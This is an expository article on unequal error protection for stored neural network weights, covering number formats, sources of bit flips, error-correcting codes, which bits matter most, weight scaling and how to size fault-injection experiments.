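# Unequal error protection for neural network parameters

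## Stored weights, bit errors and error-correcting codes

Unequal error protection (UEP) protects the most important bits of data with the strongest error-correcting codes. In a neural network, the data are mostly weights, the numbers learned in training that the network uses to compute every output. Memory stores these weights as bits, and occasionally a bit flips, so that a stored 0 is read as 1 or a 1 as 0. Most flips have no visible effect, but a few can ruin the output. The usual remedy is uniform protection, which applies the same code strength to every stored bit and needs more memory as the network grows. UEP is meant to reduce the memory needed for a given level of protection, or to improve protection without using more memory.

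### How memory holds a weight

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the result to later neurons. Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025), in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, protect a small digit-recognising network that has 80,680 weights, while large language models have billions.

Many networks keep their weights as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. A 32-bit floating-point number (FP32) has a sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that read as a whole number $e$, and 23 fraction bits $f$, which many papers call the mantissa. Its value is

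$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1.f)_2$$

The 1 before the binary point is implicit, so it is not stored. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (Huang, Siegel and Jiang, 2020) gives the example of a weight with sign 0, exponent 01111000 and a fraction of 011 followed by zeros. The exponent field is 120, which gives a factor of $2^{-7}$. Binary 1.011 is 1.375, so the weight is $1.375 \times 2^{-7} = 0.0107421875$.

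The two common 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, share out their bits differently. The last column gives the same weight in each format.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Subtracted from $e$ | 0.0107421875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 127 | 0 01111000 01100000000000000000000 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 01000 0110000000 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 127 | 0 01111000 0110000 |

BF16 has the layout of FP32 without the last 16 fraction bits, so it covers nearly the same range at much lower precision. FP16 has three more fraction bits than BF16 but a far narrower range. In all three formats, the formula does not apply when the exponent bits are all zeros, which represent zero and very small numbers, or all ones, which represent infinity or "not a number".

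Engineers often shrink a trained network further by quantising it, which means rounding each weight to a small integer and keeping one scale factor for a whole group of weights. In INT8 the integer takes eight bits, normally in two's complement, where the top bit counts as −128 and the others count as 64, 32 and so on down to 1. The number 19 is 00010011, and −19 is 11101101. The 8-bit format in the paper by Huang and colleagues instead has a sign bit followed by a magnitude, so 10010011 means −19 rather than −109, its value in two's complement. Readers therefore need to check which format an experiment used when interpreting its findings about the top bit of an 8-bit weight.

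Rounding a weight to INT8 moves it by a fraction of a quantization step, which networks usually tolerate, but a bit flip can change it by much more. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RangeGuard* that flipping the top exponent bit of a BF16 weight turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

### Why bits flip

The classic cause of bit errors is radiation. A high-energy particle, perhaps from cosmic rays or the chip's own packaging, frees electric charge in a memory cell and flips the stored bit. The hardware is undamaged, and rewriting the bit corrects the error. Engineers call this a soft error, unlike a hard error, which comes from a physical defect.

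Published estimates of soft error rates vary widely. *Hard Data on Soft Errors* (2009), an assessment of graphics processors (GPUs), quotes estimates for memory from $5 \times 10^{-14}$ to $4 \times 10^{-7}$ errors per bit per hour. A language model with 8 billion BF16 weights occupies 128 billion bits, so it would have one flip every six or seven days at the low rate and about 51,000 flips an hour at the high rate. The flux of cosmic rays is about thirteen times higher at 10,200 feet than at sea level.

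Ko and colleagues cite Meta's training run for the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Uncorrectable errors in the GPUs' stacked memory interrupted the run 72 times in 54 days, or once every 18 hours on average, even though both the memory chips and the processors used error correction.

Some bit flips result from lowering the supply voltage to save energy. Memory cells begin to fail below a certain voltage, and *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) reports that failures increase exponentially as the voltage drops. These failures differ from radiation errors. According to *BERRY* (2023), which studies low-voltage hardware for autonomous systems, the same cells fail on every read at a given voltage, so reading again does not help, and the pattern of bad cells differs from chip to chip. Several bad cells can fall in one memory word, which may be more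 than a standard error-correcting code can repair.

Memory that stores bits as electric charge can also lose or gain charge. Main memory (DRAM) cells leak charge, so the hardware has to refresh them many times a second. Flash memory holds its charge without power, but *Experimental Study on System-Level Performance Impact of Read Disturbance in Modern SSDs* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways that charge can still change. Charge leaks away over time. Each cycle of writing and erasing damages the cell, so it gains and loses charge more easily. Reading one page of a block applies a voltage to all the others, which slightly programs them.

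Read disturbance matters for neural networks because inference reads the same weights over and over. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HBFresh*, study high-bandwidth flash, which has been proposed for storing language model weights next to the GPU. In their simulation with the weights of a real 32-billion-weight model, a block took a median of 4.21 million reads before its first page came within one error of the most its code could correct. At the highest bandwidth in the specification, that takes about fifty minutes of continuous reading. The errors only change 1s to 0s, because the disturbance only adds charge.

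An attacker can cause bit flips deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of DRAM so rapidly that charge leaks from the neighbouring row. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a discrete GPU, in *GPUHammer*, with error correction switched off. A later attack, GPUThor, overwhelms error correction by flipping several bits at once. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026) still advises operators to keep error correction on, though not as a complete defence.

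### Fault models

Researchers rarely wait for real faults. They simulate them, and the conclusions depend a good deal on the model they pick.

In the most common error model, each stored bit flips independently with the same probability, the bit error rate (BER). *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* uses this model for low-voltage memory because the locations of faulty cells are effectively random across chips. Hassan and Rehman (2026), in *UniCASE*, instead flip a fixed number of bits and divide it by the total number of bits to get the BER. For a large network, the two methods are nearly equivalent.

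The same BER means more flipped bits in a larger network, so comparing networks by BER can mislead. In experiments by Ko and colleagues, the image classifier ResNet-50 began to break down at a BER of $10^{-8}$, while the language model Llama-3.1-8B already lost accuracy at $10^{-10}$. They take this as a sign that language models are more fragile, probably because of how their layers pass errors along, but much of the gap may come from size. In BF16, those rates amount to about four flipped weight bits in ResNet-50, which has some 25 million weights, and about thirteen in the Llama model. These counts are rough because the experiments also corrupted intermediate results.

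A second error model is the single upset, in which one bit flips once and the experimenter observes the result. It suits errors caused by radiation at ordinary rates, and it isolates the effect of one bit position.

Flips also come in bursts, because one particle can upset several cells. According to *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025), these bursts are hard to count when a test reads the memory only after a long exposure, since separate hits can look like one burst and one particle's scattered flips can look like separate hits. In Hassan and Rehman's fault injections, 2% of the faults affect two adjacent bits and 1% affect three. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, also test bursts of two and three adjacent bits. Some hardware faults affect far more bits. Ko and colleagues say that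 one defective driver circuit in stacked memory can corrupt all 32 bits it serves in an access.

A worn or defective memory cell may be stuck at 0 or at 1. It causes an error only when the bit stored there should have the other value. With random data, that would be half the time, but Hassan and Rehman found that the highest exponent bits hardly vary across the weights of the networks they profiled. In one of those positions, a cell stuck at the usual value would rarely cause an error, while a cell stuck at the other value would corrupt nearly any weight stored there.

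### A Hamming code, decoded by hand

An error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to data so that a decoder can find and correct a limited number of flipped bits. The data bits and their check bits form a codeword, which the decoder handles as one unit.

A small Hamming code has four data bits and three check bits. Number the positions 1 to 7. The powers of two (1, 2 and 4) hold check bits and the rest hold data. Each data position is a sum of powers of two, and those powers name the checks that cover it: position 6 is 4 + 2, so checks 4 and 2 cover it. This gives three groups:

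- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The encoder sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s. Suppose the data is 1011 and the bit at position 6 flips in memory.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
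| Written | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Read back | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The decoder counts the 1s in each group again. Group 1 is now 0, 1, 0, 1, which still has an even number of 1s. Group 2 (1, 1, 0, 1) and group 4 (0, 0, 0, 1) each have an odd number, so their checks fail. The decoder records 1 for a failed check and 0 for a passed one, in the order 4, 2, 1, which gives the syndrome 110. In binary, 110 is 6, the position of the damaged bit, so the decoder flips that bit to restore the data. A syndrome of 000 means that the decoder detects no error.

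Now suppose positions 3 and 6 both flip. The syndrome is 101, or 5, so the decoder flips position 5, which was correct. Three of the four data bits are now wrong, up from two. This is called a miscorrection, and it is why using a code can be worse than using none when there are more errors than the code can correct.

### SECDED, BCH and Reed–Solomon codes

The standard fix for that weakness is one more check bit, which makes the number of 1s in the whole codeword even. A single flip makes the total odd, and the decoder corrects it as before. Two flips leave the total even but the syndrome nonzero, so the decoder detects the double error but cannot locate the wrong bits. Three flips make the total odd again, and the decoder can treat them as a single flip. The result is called a SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection) code. The code does not specify how to handle a detected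 double error; Raji and colleagues set the whole weight to zero.

A code with $r$ check bits has $2^r$ possible syndromes. To correct any single-bit error in a codeword with $k$ data bits, the decoder needs a different syndrome for each of the $k + r$ positions and one more for "no error", so $2^r \ge k + r + 1$. For 64 data bits, seven check bits are enough, and an eighth to detect double errors brings the total to the usual SECDED overhead of 12.5%. The overhead falls as codewords get longer, from 37.5% for a single 16-bit weight with its own code (six check bits) to about 7% for 128 data bits (nine check bits).

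Longer codewords need proportionally fewer check bits but give weaker protection, since each codeword gets only one correction. Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers*, note that a 128-bit memory line holds eight FP16 weights, so an error can be corrected in only one of them. Their two small image classifiers each take up 181,740,800 bits in FP32, and SECDED on 64-bit lines adds 22,717,600 check bits. Accuracy stayed high up to a BER of $10^{-5}$. A rough calculation gives much the same limit. At that rate, a 72-bit codeword has two or more flips with a probability of about $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$, so an average of 0.7 of the 2.84 million codewords would be beyond repair. At $10^{-4}$, the average is about 70.

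BCH codes let the designer choose the number of correctable flips, $t$. A full-length BCH codeword has $2^m - 1$ bits and needs at most $mt$ check bits. With $m = 7$, correcting two flips takes 14 check bits and correcting three takes 21. Memory words seldom have the full length, so designers shorten the code by fixing some data positions at zero and not storing them. For 64 data bits, correcting two flips then adds about 22% more bits. Some codes for weights have a much higher proportion of check bits. *SANAI* (2026), a defence against deliberate flips, uses 88 check bits for each 48-bit message, though only for part of the network.

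Reed–Solomon codes correct errors in symbols, which are groups of several bits. A codeword of $n$ symbols, $k$ of them data, can correct up to $\lfloor (n-k)/2 \rfloor$ wrong symbols, however many bits are wrong in each. This suits bursts of errors but wastes correction capacity on scattered single-bit flips. Each additional symbol corrected also requires two more check symbols. Ko and colleagues describe GPU memory with 2 check bytes for every 32 bytes of data. With one-byte symbols, that is enough to correct one byte, but realistic faults can damage four bytes in the same block, and correcting those would require eight check bytes.

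### Protecting the task

Designers of ordinary storage don't know what the bits will represent, so they try to minimise the number that remain wrong after decoding. Huang and colleagues argue that storage for a neural network should instead preserve task performance, such as the share of images that the network classifies correctly. Suppose that one copy of a network has a thousand wrong bits, all at the very end of the fractions, and another has a single wrong bit at the top of an exponent. The first copy is very likely the one that still works, even though it has a thousand times as many errors. Under this goal, replacing a damaged weight with zero or a rough value may also be a good enough repair.

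Unequal error protection uses stronger codes for bits whose corruption matters more. The idea was developed in communications before it was applied to neural networks. Borade, Nakiboğlu and Zheng (2008), in *Unequal Error Protection*, credit Masnick and Wolf with the first systematic treatment in coding theory. They give packet headers as an example, because a damaged header can lose the whole packet. They also prove that as a fixed-length code without feedback approaches the highest rate a noisy channel allows, it cannot make the error probability of even one favoured bit fall exponentially with the length of the code, so protecting a few bits that strongly requires a lower data rate.

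Unequal error control is a wider term. Fujiwara, Ritthongpitak and Kitakami (1998), in *Optimal two-level unequal error control codes for computer systems*, used it for computer words in which addresses or control information matter more than the rest. *Flexible Unequal Error Control Codes with Selectable Error Detection and Correction Levels* (Saiz-Adalid, Gil-Vicente and colleagues, 2013) instead uses it for codes whose digits face different error rates. For neural networks, the term usefully covers any treatment that varies with importance, including treatments that use no conventional code. Ahmadilivani and colleagues overwrite the two lowest fraction bits of each weight with copies of its top exponent bit, then take a majority vote among the three when they read that bit. Mubarik and colleagues propose keeping the less important bits in a separate part of the memory that runs at a lower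 voltage.

The simplest kind of UEP is selective protection, in which a code protects some bits and leaves the rest unprotected. Its overhead is the redundancy, which Huang and colleagues define as the number of check bits divided by the total number of data bits, protected or not. If a code adds 12.5% to the bits it protects and covers only the sign and exponent of each BF16 weight, which take up nine of the 16 bits, the redundancy is about 7%.

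## Work out what one flipped bit does to a weight

Coding only the sign and exponent of each weight makes sense only if those bits matter most. An engineer can check much of this with arithmetic on the number format, before running the network. In 8-bit integers, the top two bits account for nearly all of the expected error. But in floating-point weights, some of the highest exponent bits matter less than bits several places below them.

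### Integer weights

In an integer format, flipping bit $j$, counting from 0 at the low end, changes the weight by exactly $2^j$ quantization steps, whatever the weight's value. This holds for the top bit in two's complement too. In an 8-bit weight, that bit contributes −128 when set, so flipping it changes the weight by 128 steps. For example, flipping the top bit of 19 gives −109, and flipping the lowest bit gives 18.

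Suppose that every bit has the same small probability $p$ of flipping. The expected squared error of a $B$-bit weight, measured in steps, is then about

$$p\,(4^0 + 4^1 + \dots + 4^{B-1}) = p\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}$$

For INT8, the sum in brackets is 21,845. The top bit contributes 16,384 (75%) and the next bit contributes 4,096, so together they account for 94%. The four lowest bits together contribute 0.4%. The top bits have almost the same shares at other integer widths, because each bit counts four times as much as the one below it.

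Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the exact version for a neuron with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_i$:

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}\sum_i x_i^2 \;+\; p^2\Big(\sum_i x_i(1+2w_i)\Big)^2$$

The second term appears because random flips pull each weight, on average, slightly towards −1/2, so the errors can add up instead of cancelling. For a single INT8 weight with an input of 1 and a BER of $10^{-4}$, the first term is about 2.2 and the second is at most 0.00065, so the second term barely changes the 75% figure.

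This result does not carry over to 8-bit formats with a separate sign bit, where flipping the sign bit turns $w$ into $-w$, an error of $2|w|$. For a weight of 19 steps, that error is 38 steps, compared with 64 steps from flipping the highest magnitude bit. The highest magnitude bit then accounts for 59% of the expected squared error and the sign bit for 21%. Flipping the sign bit causes the larger error only for weights larger than 32 steps, and most trained weights are small.

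Integer errors are also bounded. A quantiser normally chooses the scale factor to make the largest weight in a group nearly fill the range, so even the worst flip in INT8 changes a weight by roughly the size of that largest weight.

The scale factor is the exception. It is usually a floating-point number, and a flip in its exponent multiplies every weight in the group by the same wrong factor. Many formats also keep a zero-point, an integer that the hardware subtracts from each stored weight before scaling, and a flip there shifts the whole group. Bacellar and colleagues point out that random flips seldom land on these shared numbers. In a layer of a million INT8 weights with a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero-point, they occupy 40 of about eight million bits, so protecting them very strongly would add almost no overhead. Smaller groups need more scales: with a 16-bit scale for every 128 four-bit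 weights, the scales take up 3% of all the bits, but a flip in one scale affects only 128 weights.

### Floating-point weights

In floating point, the size of the error depends on both the weight and the bit. Ko and colleagues work through the three fields of a BF16 number, and the same rules hold for FP16 and FP32. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight by $2|w|$. Flipping one fraction bit changes it by at most $|w|/2$, and flipping all of them changes it by less than $|w|$. Flipping an exponent bit with place value $m$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by $2^m$, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the weight by $2^m$.

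Papers number the exponent bits in conflicting ways, so it is safest to name them by place value. The highest exponent bit in FP32 is the 128s bit. Huang and colleagues, who count from the sign, call it bit 1. *CRAFT* (Nguyen, Imran and colleagues, 2023), a study of networks stored in newer kinds of memory, calls it bit 30, and *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), a study of deliberate attacks, calls it bit 31.

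Take the weight 0.0107421875 again, which is $1.375 \times 2^{-7}$ with the exponent field 01111000, or 120. In FP32 and BF16, single flips do the following:

| Bit | Flip | New exponent field | New weight | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | 120 | −0.0107 | 0.0215 |
| 128s | 0 to 1 | 248 | $3.7 \times 10^{36}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{36}$ |
| 64s | 1 to 0 | 56 | $5.8 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0.0107 |
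| 32s | 1 to 0 | 88 | $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.0107 |
| 16s | 1 to 0 | 104 | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0107 |
| 8s | 1 to 0 | 112 | 0.00004 | 0.0107 |
| 4s | 0 to 1 | 124 | 0.172 | 0.161 |
| 2s | 0 to 1 | 122 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| 1s | 0 to 1 | 121 | 0.0215 | 0.0107 |
| Top fraction bit | 0 to 1 | 120 | 0.0146 | 0.0039 |

Flipping the top exponent bit turns the weight into a number around $10^{36}$, while flipping the bit next to it leaves almost zero. The four 1-to-0 flips leave very different remainders, but all are so small that each flip in effect deletes the weight, which is half the error of a sign flip. Flipping the 4s bit causes fifteen times as much error as flipping the 64s bit, even though the 4s bit is four places lower.

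The damage is even worse for a weight that is at least 1 but less than 2. Its exponent field is 01111111, so flipping the 128s bit makes the field all ones, which turns exactly 1.0 into infinity and any other value in that range into "not a number".

FP16 limits the worst case because its exponent has only five bits. The same weight has the exponent field 01000 in FP16. Flipping the top bit adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536 to give 704, still enough to wreck a neuron's output in some cases. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected faults into the computations of language models rather than into their stored weights. It likewise found that the top exponent bit of FP16 did by far the most harm and that BF16 was more vulnerable overall.

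### Why the highest bits are not always the most important

Huang and colleagues found in 2020 that it can be a mistake to protect bits in order of place value, such as the 64s bit before the 4s bit. They gave two reasons: a 0-to-1 flip in the exponent does far more harm than a 1-to-0 flip, and some exponent bits in trained weights nearly always hold the same value, so they can nearly always flip in only one direction.

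The second reason is the size of the weights. Every number with a magnitude from $2^{-15}$ (about 0.00003) up to 2 has an exponent field that begins 0111. *Terminal Brain Damage* states that most parameters fall in this range and concludes that flips in the 64s, 32s and 16s bits are mostly inconsequential. Huang and colleagues counted the bits at every position in the image classifier ResNet-18 and found that the 128s bit was always 0 and the 64s and 32s bits were nearly always 1.

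Language models have the same pattern, and the best counts come from research on compression, where predictable bits save space. In *ZipServ*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 3,875 weight matrices from four families of language models in BF16. On average, seven consecutive exponent values, out of 256 possible, covered 97.1% of the weights. *LCT* (2026) reports that nine to eleven exponent values cover at least 99% of the weights in each large group of Nemotron-H-8B. By contrast, *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that the sign and fraction bits are close to random, so a flip there is about as likely to change a 0 to a 1 as a 1 to a 0.

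Finding the bit positions that hardly vary in a particular network takes little work. Hassan and Rehman average each bit position over all the weights, and an average near 0 or 1 means the bit has the same value in nearly all of them.

The two reasons can be put together in a rough calculation. Suppose that the weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. A run of seven exponent values then covers 98% of them, close to what Fan and colleagues measured. The average weight has a magnitude of 0.016, and flipping one bit of a randomly chosen weight gives these average changes:

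| Bit | Weights with a 0 there | Average change from a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 50% | 0.032 |
| 128s | 100% | $5.4 \times 10^{36}$ |
| 64s | almost none | 0.016 |
| 32s | almost none | 0.016 |
| 16s | 0.1% | 0.017 |
| 8s | 30% | 0.31 |
| 4s | 71% | 0.22 |
| 2s | 64% | 0.035 |
| 1s | 48% | 0.012 |
| Top fraction bit | 59% | 0.006 |

After the 128s bit, the most dangerous exponent bits are the 8s and 4s bits. They are low enough in the exponent to be 0 fairly often, and flipping one from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 256 or 16, respectively. If the format were all that mattered, a designer could protect these three bits of each BF16 weight instead of the sign and the whole exponent. With a code that adds 12.5% to the bits it covers, the redundancy would fall from about 7% to 2.3%.

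Results from real networks fit this fairly well. When Nguyen and colleagues disturbed one bit position at a time in an FP32 ResNet-18, errors in the 128s and 8s bits had the largest effects, and sign errors had little effect. They describe the 128s bit as the first zero of the exponent and the 8s bit as the second, and cite earlier work that found the second zero there in 96% of the weights of two other image classifiers. The second zero is in a lower bit in networks with larger weights. In the worked example, it is the 4s bit.

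Huang and colleagues tested how the direction of a bit flip affects accuracy, using an FP32 ResNet-18 trained to sort small images into ten classes. They first flipped only 1s to 0s, gradually raising the error probability from zero to 1%, and accuracy barely moved. When they then added flips from 0 to 1, accuracy fell sharply. In a second test they reversed the order, and accuracy fell sharply at the start.

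However, these tests do not isolate the effect of flip direction. Every 128s bit in this network held a 0, so only the 0-to-1 flips included errors in that bit. At an error probability of 1%, about 117,000 of the network's 11.7 million weights would have been multiplied by $2^{128}$, which alone would probably destroy the network.

Their comparison of two learned methods for choosing which bits to protect is more informative. TopBits always chooses the first few bits of each weight, while BitMask can choose bits in any position. In several layers, BitMask skipped the 64s and 32s bits and chose the 16s, 8s and 4s bits. The researchers gave both methods the same number of bits per layer, then put errors only into bits that one method had chosen and the other had not. Accuracy changed little when the errors were in bits only TopBits had chosen, but dropped sharply when they were in bits only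 BitMask had chosen. Both methods presumably chose the 128s bit, in which case it doesn't affect this result.

The 16s bit is the one surprise, since the calculation above gives it almost no importance. In a weight below 0.00003 in magnitude, this bit is normally 0, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 65,536. Under the normal distribution, only about one weight in 800 is that small, but a layer with many weights very close to zero would have more.

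### Scaling the weights before storage

The first 0 in the pattern 0111 is the 128s bit. As long as it stays 0, the exponent field cannot exceed 127, so no combination of other flips can give a weight a magnitude of 2 or more. A magnitude just under 2 is still almost 200 times too large for a weight that should be 0.01.

Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, lower the limit of 2 by multiplying all the weights in a layer by a constant before storing them and dividing by the same constant after reading them back. They use the largest constant that keeps every stored number below 2. The division then reduces the limit to just above the layer's original largest weight.

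Suppose the largest weight in a layer is a little under 0.0625, which allows a scaling constant of 32. The weight 0.0107421875 is then multiplied by 32 and stored as 0.34375, with the exponent field 01111101. Apart from the 128s bit, only the 2s bit is 0. Flipping the 2s bit multiplies the weight by 4, giving about 0.043 after division by 32. Without scaling, a flip of the 4s bit could have multiplied the weight by 16.

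Increasing weights past 2 is counterproductive. The exponent field of 2.0 is 10000000, so the 64s, 32s and 16s bits change from 1 to 0 there, and flipping any of them multiplies the number by at least 65,536. In the experiments, accuracy dropped once the largest stored weight passed 2.

In fixed-point formats, a flip moves the stored number by a fixed amount, and the division shrinks that amount. The 8-bit format in these tests had a fixed range from −2 to just under 2, and the unscaled weights left most of it unused. A quantiser that fits a scale factor to each layer already uses the full range, so it should gain little from this method.

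The reported gains are large. The tests covered four image classifiers, with ten rounds of random flips for each setting. In FP32, at a BER of $10^{-3}$, ResNet-50 classified 53.8% of images correctly with the best scaling, 4.8% in the comparison runs and 76.2% with no errors. In the 8-bit format, at a BER of $10^{-4}$, it classified 68.8% correctly with the best scaling, 14.4% in the comparison runs and 72.3% with no errors. It is not quite clear what the comparison runs were. Under the paper's formula, their label would mean weights scaled to a maximum of 1 rather than unscaled weights, in which case the gain over ordinary storage could be different.

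The floating-point tests exclude flips in the top exponent bit, which do the most damage. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh suggest protecting that bit with an error-correcting code, or clamping every weight to between −2 and 2 so that the bit is always 0 and can be restored without extra storage. Only two weights in the four classifiers lay outside that range, and clamping lowered the accuracy of one classifier, AlexNet, by about one percentage point.

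The method also needs a division for every weight it reads. Dividing only the network's final outputs avoids most of those divisions, but it does not suit networks with strongly nonlinear activation functions such as the sigmoid. In AlexNet, it reduced accuracy from 56.6% to 54.1%.

### What the format cannot tell

This kind of arithmetic gives two weights with identical bits the same score wherever they are in the network, but errors in them can have very different effects. An error of $\Delta w$ in a weight changes the neuron's sum by $\Delta w \times x$, where $x$ is that weight's input. If the input is zero, the weight can take any finite value without changing the output. The effect also depends on the layer. When Huang and colleagues put errors into one layer of ResNet-18 at a time, the same BER hurt some layers much more than others.

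The direction of an error can also matter. The same bit flip changes weights of 0.01 and −0.01 by equal amounts in opposite directions, but *Terminal Brain Damage* reports that positive weights were more vulnerable than negative ones in a network for reading handwritten digits. A likely reason is the activation function ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. An enormous positive sum therefore reaches the next layer, while an enormous negative one becomes 0.

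Working out how errors combine is harder still. Bacellar and colleagues show that when the errors within one neuron are independent and average to zero, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of inputs. If the errors share a nonzero average, its contribution grows with the square of that number, so the small second term in their integer formula can matter in a very wide layer.

For depth, they use a simple model in which each layer adds new squared error $\nu$ and multiplies the squared error from the layer before by $\lambda^2$. After $L$ layers the total is

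$$\nu\,\frac{1-\lambda^{2L}}{1-\lambda^2}$$

or $L\nu$ if $\lambda$ is exactly 1. With 30 layers, a $\lambda^2$ of 0.9 gives a total of about $9.6\nu$, while 1.1 gives about $165\nu$. A modest difference in how layers pass errors on therefore changes the outcome seventeenfold, with the same format and the same flips. Real layers do not share a single value of $\lambda$, and the value for each one depends on the trained weights and on the input, neither of which appears anywhere in the number format.

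## Measure criticality by injecting faults

Fault injection measures a bit's criticality directly. An engineer flips chosen bits in a copy of the network, scores the copy on a task and compares that score with the undamaged network's.

Testing every bit is feasible only for small networks. *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) tested every bit of the 268,346 weights in ResNet-20, an FP32 image classifier. The study fixed each bit at 0 and then at 1, and classified 10,000 test images each time. The 17,174,144 experiments took about 37 days on a desktop GPU, although half of them changed nothing because the bit already had that value. For larger networks, engineers have to test a sample of the bits or flip many at once.

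### Setting up the experiment

An engineer first has to choose which numbers to corrupt. Weights stay in memory between inputs, while the network computes its intermediate results (activations) again for each input. LLMFI, the fault injector in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, can corrupt a weight in a language model just before a layer uses it, or an activation just after a layer produces it. It also makes the model always output the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word), so any change in the answer comes from the fault and not from random sampling. LLMFI adds about 10% to 15% to the running time.

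The fault model should match the errors that reach the network. *Aspis* (Schmedding, Yang and colleagues) assumes a SECDED code already corrects single flips, so it flips two or three bits of the same weight.

A single error rate is rarely enough to measure criticality, so a useful test covers a range of rates, including the one expected from the real memory. Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of ResNet-18 barely changed until the BER passed a threshold, then fell steeply. Every bit looks harmless in a test far below the threshold, while far above it the network fails almost regardless of which bits the engineer protects.

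When the flips are random, the engineer repeats the test with new random positions. Huang and colleagues used 100 repeats for each protection scheme. Peng, Zheng and colleagues used 10 in *Generalizing Functional Error Correction for Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024).

Accuracy can hide the damage from bit flips, because some flips turn wrong answers into right ones. In one test by Mubarik and colleagues, the accuracy of the image classifier ViT-L/16 rose from 80.20% to 80.34% after bit flips. Schmedding and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only the images that the undamaged network classifies correctly and counting how many the damaged network gets wrong.

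Finally, the engineer decides how much loss to tolerate, such as one percentage point of accuracy. This is best done before seeing the results, because a looser limit makes more bits look safe to leave unprotected.

### Where to put the flips

Flipping the same bit position in every number isolates the effect of that position. This test is far harsher than real memory errors, so a position that passes is probably safe at ordinary error rates, though one that fails may still be harmless when only one number in a million is wrong.

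Raghapur and Stamp (2026), in *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning*, used a cumulative version of this test, flipping the lowest bits of every FP32 weight together. An LSTM, a network designed for sequences, kept its accuracy until they had flipped about 22 of the 23 fraction bits. Flipping the lowest 22 changes each weight by less than half its size. However, the LSTM had a fairly easy task, telling malicious Android apps from harmless ones using 215 yes-or-no features.

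Random flips at a chosen BER resemble real memory errors more closely, but a few dangerous bit positions can dominate the result. In FP32, one random flip in 32 lands on the exponent's 128s bit. If those flips ruin the network, the engineer learns almost nothing from the test about the other 31 positions. The engineer can then exempt that bit from errors, as if an error-correcting code protected it, and rerun the test to measure the effect of the other flips.

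Corrupting one layer at a time shows where in the network errors do the most harm. But at a given BER, a layer with ten times as many weights receives ten times as many flips, so the results reflect both the layer's sensitivity and its size. Finding a large layer that tolerates the errors is especially useful, because leaving it unprotected saves many check bits.

### How many injections are enough

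When each experiment injects a single fault, the aim is usually to estimate what share of all possible faults would cause a failure. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, showed how to choose the number of injections for a given margin of error and level of confidence. The formula is

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible faults, $e$ is the margin of error and $p$ is the share of faults that cause a failure. The constant $t$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. Since $p$ is unknown before the experiment, the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

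For ResNet-20, $N$ is 17,174,144. With a margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence, the denominator is

$$1 + 0.0001 \times \frac{17{,}174{,}143}{2.58^2 \times 0.25} \approx 1{,}033$$

so $n$ is 16,625. MobileNetV2, another image classifier in the study by Ruospo and colleagues, has eight times as many possible faults but needs only 16,639 injections. However large the network, the number never exceeds 16,641, although each injection takes longer in a larger one.

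A sample of this size is enough to estimate the failure rate of the whole network, but not to rank its parts. Only about 27 of the 16,625 faults would fall in the first layer of ResNet-20, and an estimate from 27 faults could be off by as much as 25 percentage points. To compare bit positions within layers, Ruospo and colleagues apply the formula separately to each position in each layer, which raises the total to 4,885,760 injections, or 28% of all possible faults. Identifying critical weights is even harder. Schmedding and colleagues note that the usual 1,000 random injections give a margin of error of three percentage points at 95% confidence but don't identify which weights are critical.

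If the number of injections is already fixed, the same formula gives the margin:

$$e = t\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

*SPINE* (2026), a study of faults that accumulate in quantised networks, uses the formula this way to check how well its sample represents each layer.

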